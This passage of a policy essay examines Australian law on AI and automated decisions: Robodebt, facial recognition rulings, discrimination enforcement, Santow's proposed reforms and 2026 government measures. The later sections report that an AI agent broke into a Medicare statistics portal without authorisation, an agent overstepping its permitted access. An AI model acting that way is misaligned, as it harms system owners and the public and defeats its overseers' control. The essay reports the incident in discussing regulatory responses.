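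These cases confirm that privacy law applies to AI, but also that enforcement can be slow. More than seven years passed between Bunnings' first scans and the tribunal's ruling, and none of the three determinations imposed a fine, because the regulator has to go to court for a civil penalty. Enforcement can also end with a company being allowed to use the technology. That doesn't necessarily undermine Santow's argument, because he does not oppose every use of facial recognition, but it helps to explain why he also wants a law specific to the technology.

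### Administrative law: Robodebt

Robodebt was the federal government's automated scheme for recovering welfare payments between 2015 and 2019. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, although entitlement to benefits depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. For example, a student might earn $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half. The system would average her $13,000 to $500 a fortnight, which would make it look as if she had hidden income while on benefits. Unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips from years earlier, she would get a debt notice.

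The scheme was unlawful under existing law. In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaging alone could not establish a debt. When the court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about $1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. The settlement added $112 million in compensation to the refunds, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. A royal commission concluded in July 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

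People could challenge their debts, and some won, but a win cancelled only that person's debt. In 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled several times that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

Robodebt is a better example of automation than of AI, since its central calculation was simple arithmetic. In Santow's view, that makes no legal difference. He, Davis and Farthing wrote that the lesson was to put strong guardrails on government's use of computers, rather than to "throw out all the computers".

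### Complaints about decisions that people cannot see

In the consumer and privacy cases, someone other than the victim usually found the problem. The ACCC used Trivago's own data. The consumer group CHOICE raised concerns in 2022 about cameras in Bunnings and Kmart, which prompted the regulator's investigations, according to Mehta Krensel and Mourad in *Facial Recognition in the Spotlight Again*. Robodebt victims, by contrast, at least received a letter demanding money.

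Discrimination law mostly leaves enforcement to the person who suffered the discrimination. As Lattimore and colleagues point out, she has to understand the basis of the decision and then prove each legal element, yet people often don't know how a company decided about them. The applicant whom the engineering firm rejected may never suspect that she has a claim. If so, enforcement is weak partly because of how the law is designed, and not just because regulators fail to use it. A bigger budget would help the Commission settle complaints faster, but people who don't know that anything happened to them still wouldn't complain. Boughey (2026) also observes in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that generative AI has drastically increased the workload of many bodies that handle complaints.

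Sex discrimination at work is a partial exception. Since December 2022, employers have had a duty to take reasonable and proportionate measures to prevent it, and a year later the Commission gained the power to investigate compliance without waiting for a complaint. The Commission could therefore ask the engineering firm how it had tested its program. But parliament had to amend the Sex Discrimination Act to create this duty and power, and the race, disability and age discrimination Acts have no equivalent duty.

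So "enforce first" already requires some new law, at least for discrimination. Santow answers that he never proposed enforcement alone. Sadler reported, in the same 2019 interview in which Santow called enforcement the primary problem, that the Commission also wanted laws requiring organisations to tell people about AI-informed decisions and explain them, and an AI Safety Commissioner to help existing regulators understand the technology. On this view, the ban on discrimination can stay as it is while parliament makes breaches easier to find.

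That is a reasonable answer, but notice would solve only part of the problem. The applicant would learn that a program had ranked her, and an explanation might show that her career break had lowered her score. She still would not know that the firm had shortlisted men at twice the rate of women. Discovering that requires comparing the results for all applicants, so the law would have to either make the firm test its program and disclose the results or give a regulator the power to demand them.

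## The gaps Santow wants filled, and what Australia has done

The job applicant's difficulties help explain why Santow does not rely on enforcement alone. He wrote in the foreword to the Commission's 2021 report that "some targeted reform is needed, especially in high-risk areas", and Farthing and colleagues recommended several new laws. Most of these laws deal with situations where people have legal rights but struggle to use them.

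### Notice, privacy and review

The Commission wanted agencies and companies to tell people when AI had played a material part in a decision about them. For companies, the duty would cover decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as refusing a loan.

Parliament has partly addressed this by amending the Privacy Act. From 10 December 2026, organisations will have to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions they make using a computer program and personal information. The duty covers decisions a program makes alone and those it contributes to substantially and directly. Because the duty refers to computer programs rather than AI, it would cover simple arithmetic like Robodebt's.

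But a privacy policy is a general statement to the public, so the engineering firm would have to disclose that a program helps it choose staff, but would not have to tell a particular woman that the program had marked her down. Most businesses with a turnover of $3 million or less are exempt from the Act. Even so, general disclosure would be an advance for government, because the OAIC reported in January 2026 that only four of the 23 agencies it examined disclosed their use of automated decision making.

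The Commission also wanted people to be able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, instead of relying on a complaint to the regulator. They have had this right since 10 June 2025. A claimant must show that the defendant intentionally or recklessly intruded on her seclusion or misused information about her, that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that the invasion was serious. She must also show that the public interest in her privacy outweighs any competing public interest. These requirements are easier to meet against someone who spies deliberately than against a company that carelessly deploys a biased model.

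The Commission recommended a right to merits review of any AI-informed government decision, generally before an independent tribunal. The tribunal could replace a wrong decision with the right one, whereas a court would normally consider only whether the decision was lawful. Australia does not yet have a general right of this kind. In a July 2026 statement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, Wells, Rishworth and the other ministers responsible promised a framework to regulate automated decisions within federal agencies.

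Meanwhile, the government has been seeking wider powers to automate. According to its *Our recent policy submissions*, the Human Technology Institute raised "serious concerns" with a Senate committee in June 2026 about a bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disability. The Institute objected to the unprecedented scope of automation the bill would authorise, and asked for amendments to protect human oversight and meaningful review.

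### When a company cannot explain its own system

Suppose that the applicant has sued the engineering firm, and the firm replies that it bought the program from a supplier and has no idea how it ranks people. The Commission's answer in 2021 works in four steps:

1. A court or regulator uses a power it already has to order the firm to hand over information about the decision.
2. The firm must comply, even if its choice of technology makes this difficult.
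3. If it fails to comply because of the technology, the court or regulator may draw an adverse inference. It might infer, for example, that the program did penalise career breaks.
4. The court weighs that inference with the other evidence and decides the case.

Australian courts can already draw inferences when a party doesn't explain why it failed to produce evidence that one would expect it to have. The reform would stop parties from using "the computer is too complicated" as that explanation. It would also give companies a reason to question suppliers closely before buying. The Commission added a presumption that whoever is responsible for a decision is legally liable for it, however they made it, unless they can show otherwise.

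This proposal is quite restrained, because using AI would not by itself create a new duty for companies to give reasons. A bank that can lawfully refuse a loan without explanation when a manager decides could still do so if it used a model instead. The Commission was stricter with government, saying it should not use AI to make administrative decisions if it cannot generate reasons or a technical explanation for the person affected.

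The restraint follows from technology neutrality, since a duty that applied only to AI would treat the same refusal differently depending on the tool used to make it. It also limits the benefit, because the four steps help someone already before a court or regulator, and the applicant's first problem was reaching one.

### A model law for facial recognition

Facial recognition is the main exception to Santow's preference for technology-neutral law. The Commission recommended that federal, state and territory governments legislate specifically for it. Until they did, the Commission wanted a moratorium on using facial recognition for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, or where the risk to human rights was high, as in policing.

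No moratorium followed. In September 2022 Santow, Nicholas Davis and Lauren Perry of the Institute published a model law that parliament could adopt. Anyone developing or deploying the technology would first have to complete an impact assessment covering where and why they were using it, how accurate it was, whether people had freely consented, and whether a decision would follow automatically. They would then rate the use as base-level, elevated or high risk, and register the assessment so that the public could read it and the regulator could challenge it. Duties would increase with the rating, and high-risk uses would be unlawful apart from limited exceptions. Police, for instance, could apply for a "face warrant".

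Under this scheme, face unlock on a phone would be easy to justify because the owner can choose a passcode instead. Shoppers don't choose to have a store scan their faces at the door. Bunnings would have had to file its assessment before scanning anyone, rather than defend itself to a tribunal years later.

Parliament has not adopted the model. In 2023 it passed the Identity Verification Services Act, which governs the federal government's own identity-matching services but not cameras in shops.

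### A commissioner for the regulators

The AI Safety Commissioner is meant to fill a different gap, a lack of expertise. A discrimination or privacy regulator may have the right powers but nobody on staff who can examine how a model works. In his foreword, Santow described the new body as a "key source of expertise", which would build regulators' capacity, guide government and business, and give parliament independent advice. The Institute later called it an AI Commissioner. It would mainly help existing regulators do their jobs better, rather than act as a single regulator for all AI.

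The government instead created an AI Safety Institute within the industry department. When ministers announced it in November 2025, Santow said it would play "a key role in protecting Australians" (Human Technology Institute, 2025). The government wants the institute to test advanced models and advise existing regulators, which covers much of what the Commission wanted. But it lacks the independence of a statutory commissioner, which matters most when the adviser has to criticise the government's own systems, as somebody needed to do over Robodebt.

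### From mandatory guardrails to the National AI Plan

In September 2024, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. These included testing systems, keeping records, telling people about AI-enabled decisions and giving them a way to challenge the results. The government offered three ways to legislate: amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that would work through existing ones, or pass a single AI Act.

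Santow favoured a risk-based law, which he told UTS (2024) would bring Australia into line with the European Union and Canada. Canada's bill then lapsed in January 2025.

Santow co-wrote *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (Farthing, Perry and colleagues, 2024), the Institute's response to the proposal. He and his colleagues took no view on whether the government had the right overall mix of general and AI-specific law. They assumed the government would go ahead and tried to improve the draft. They said either the framework law or the AI Act would work if well drafted.

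Their main suggestion was to define "high risk" by reference to human rights, weighing the severity and likelihood of harm against public benefits. They opposed a blanket exemption for defence and national security bodies, and proposed extra duties to consult affected people and plan the safe decommissioning of high-risk systems. Developers and deployers would have to take "reasonable steps" to comply, but not guarantee a result.

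They also proposed a "piggy-back" provision, copied from Victoria's human rights charter. A person who already had a legal claim could add a breach of the guardrails to it. The rejected applicant, for example, could argue in her discrimination case that the firm had never tested its program. But someone with no other claim would depend on a regulator to act.

The government abandoned the proposed guardrails in its National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" and put the new AI Safety Institute's budget at A$30 million. According to the IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap*, the government said on its page about the old proposal that feedback had helped shape the plan. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the government relied on "strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks", with targeted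 changes where regulators found gaps.

In November 2024, a Senate committee recommended economy-wide legislation on high-risk AI. The Australian Government (2026) tabled its response on 1 April 2026, four months after the plan had settled whether to legislate.

### The return of mandatory rules in 2026

On 15 July 2026, in a speech titled *AI in Australia's interests*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised new Australian Standards for AI that would be "clear, consistent and mandatory". He said he hoped to bring legislation to parliament early in 2027. Most of the details concerned large data centres, which would have to underwrite new power supply, pay for their grid connections and minimise their water use. He also promised artists and journalists control over whether companies train AI on their work. He set up an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate all this, and said he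 was not trying to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk".

On 20 July, ministers added five safety priorities. Wells and colleagues promised to:

- legislate a digital duty of care, which would put the onus on AI companies to build in safety;
- consult on a second round of privacy reform;
- pursue AI safety at work through a forum of government, employers and unions;
- examine consumer law on matters such as retailers' use of surveillance to set prices;
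- develop the framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

These are closer to Santow's concerns than the data centre rules are, but only the first is a clear promise of a new law.

An accident then pushed the government further. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system, and OpenAI did not tell the government until September. A parliamentary committee on AI, set up in August, asked ministers to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

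On 10 November, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator. It would enforce standards on companies with the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The companies would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly report incidents, including any in which a model acted against its developer's intentions. The AI Safety Institute would carry out independent checks, and the regulator could seek penalties from companies that refused them, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

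The parliamentary committee had until 30 November to report, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), and finished about a week early. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported on 24 November that the committee had made more than 40 recommendations. The recommendations, which are not yet law, backed the regulator, a permanent parliamentary committee on AI and payment for creators. The committee also wanted conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. On AI at work, it asked the government only to encourage earlier consultation with staff.

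The reforms that Santow, the Commission or the Institute sought stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Reform | Status |
|---|---|
| Notice of AI in a decision | Partial: disclosure in privacy policies from 10 December 2026, but no notice to each person affected |
| Right to sue for serious invasions of privacy | In force since June 2025 |
| Merits review of AI-informed government decisions | No general right; framework for federal agencies promised |
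| No excuse for opaque AI | Not enacted |
| Facial recognition moratorium and law | No moratorium; no general law |
| AI Safety Commissioner | Not created; the AI Safety Institute does part of the job |
| Binding duties for high-risk AI | Dropped in December 2025; separate duties proposed for frontier companies |

### If existing law applies, why make more?

The National AI Plan used Santow's premise that the law already covers AI to support a conclusion he rejects. If the premise is true, a government can reasonably ask why it needs more law.

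The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic policy, made this case in an interim report in August 2025. According to White & Case's *Australian AI Update*, the commission recommended against mandatory guardrails and favoured technology-neutral law to avoid chilling innovation. More exactly, it recommended pausing work on the guardrails until the reviews of existing law were finished. It said the government should first check whether existing law could deal with a harm. If not, parliament should try a technology-neutral amendment, and write AI-specific rules only if that was impossible.

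The Productivity Commission also estimated that AI could add about A$116 billion to Australia's economic activity over a decade. This projection is for AI as a whole, with no estimate of how much of the gain guardrails would prevent, so it does not by itself count against them.

The Productivity Commission's order of steps is close to Santow's, but he has less reason to wait for another review because the Human Rights Commission had already published a list of gaps in 2021. Davis, Sacher and Santow replied for the Institute in September 2025, arguing in their *HTI submission to Productivity Commission interim report* that Australia must balance AI's possible effects on productivity against its broader impacts.

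The other difference is over enforcement. Ministers wrote in the plan that existing frameworks "are actively enforced". That is fair for consumer law but much less so for discrimination law. Someone can therefore accept that existing law applies to AI and still want new law to make it usable. The evidence favours this view, though it supports notice and disclosure requirements more strongly than it supports a general AI Act.

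Britain, unlike Australia, has a national human rights act, but the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) still described the law on AI there as "patchy and confused" and warned that some people would be unable to get redress. Some Australian groups want to go further than Santow's targeted reforms. Digital Rights Watch's *Media Release* (2025) called for separate AI legislation, and Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted a human rights framework modelled on the European Union's AI Act.

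Santow's institute also disputes the idea that regulation holds AI back. Its submission by Davis, Farthing and Santow (Human Technology Institute, 2023) welcomed the government's premise that well-considered regulation builds public trust and so helps the country benefit from AI. Survey evidence for this was encouraging at the time. In 2020, the University of Queensland and KPMG surveyed more than 2,500 Australians and found that only about a third were willing to trust AI, while 96 per cent expected regulation. People who thought existing laws were adequate were more likely to trust AI.

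That is a correlation, though, and later figures fit the argument poorly. In the 2025 edition, 36 per cent of Australians were willing to trust AI, but half used it regularly. Evidently many people will use AI without trusting it or waiting for better law, though better law may still make them more comfortable or persuade those who don't use it.

### Harms to individuals and risks from frontier models

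Santow does not appear to have commented publicly on the measures of July or November 2026, but they can still be compared with the harms he has described.

The July standards would do little for the people in his examples. Pearls and Irritations' *Australia’s new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* objected that the standards give nobody a right to know about an automated decision or contest it. The framework for federal agencies could help a welfare recipient, and privacy reform might help a shopper. But neither would help the rejected applicant find out how the engineering firm's program had treated women.

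The November regulator would probably miss her too, because it would supervise frontier companies. The simulated electricity retailer produced discriminatory results with a logistic regression, one of the simplest predictive models. Checking OpenAI's newest model would not reveal what a bank or employer had done with a much simpler one.

The 2021 reforms also leave a gap, because they mainly concern decisions that affect a particular person. The Medicare breach involved no such decision. An agent got into a government system without permission, and notice, reasons and merits review do not address that.

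The breach is also a harder test of the claim that existing law already applies. The Associated Press reported that it was unclear whether the incident broke any Australian law. The government's review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies whose models do harm that they didn't take reasonable steps to stop. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said there should never be an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Unlike an abacus, an AI agent can break into a website by itself, so a law that requires a guilty human mind may not cover the agent's actions, even if the law's wording is neutral.

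This is compatible with Santow's general position, since the proposed offence would fill a gap in the law. The Institute's work had also broadened by 2024, when its definition of high-risk AI included dangers to the economy, the environment and the rule of law, as well as to individuals. But the Commission's 2021 list is not a plan for controlling highly capable agents, which need testing before release, secure development and prompt incident reports. These duties fall on the developer and have to apply before anyone has been harmed and has a decision to challenge.
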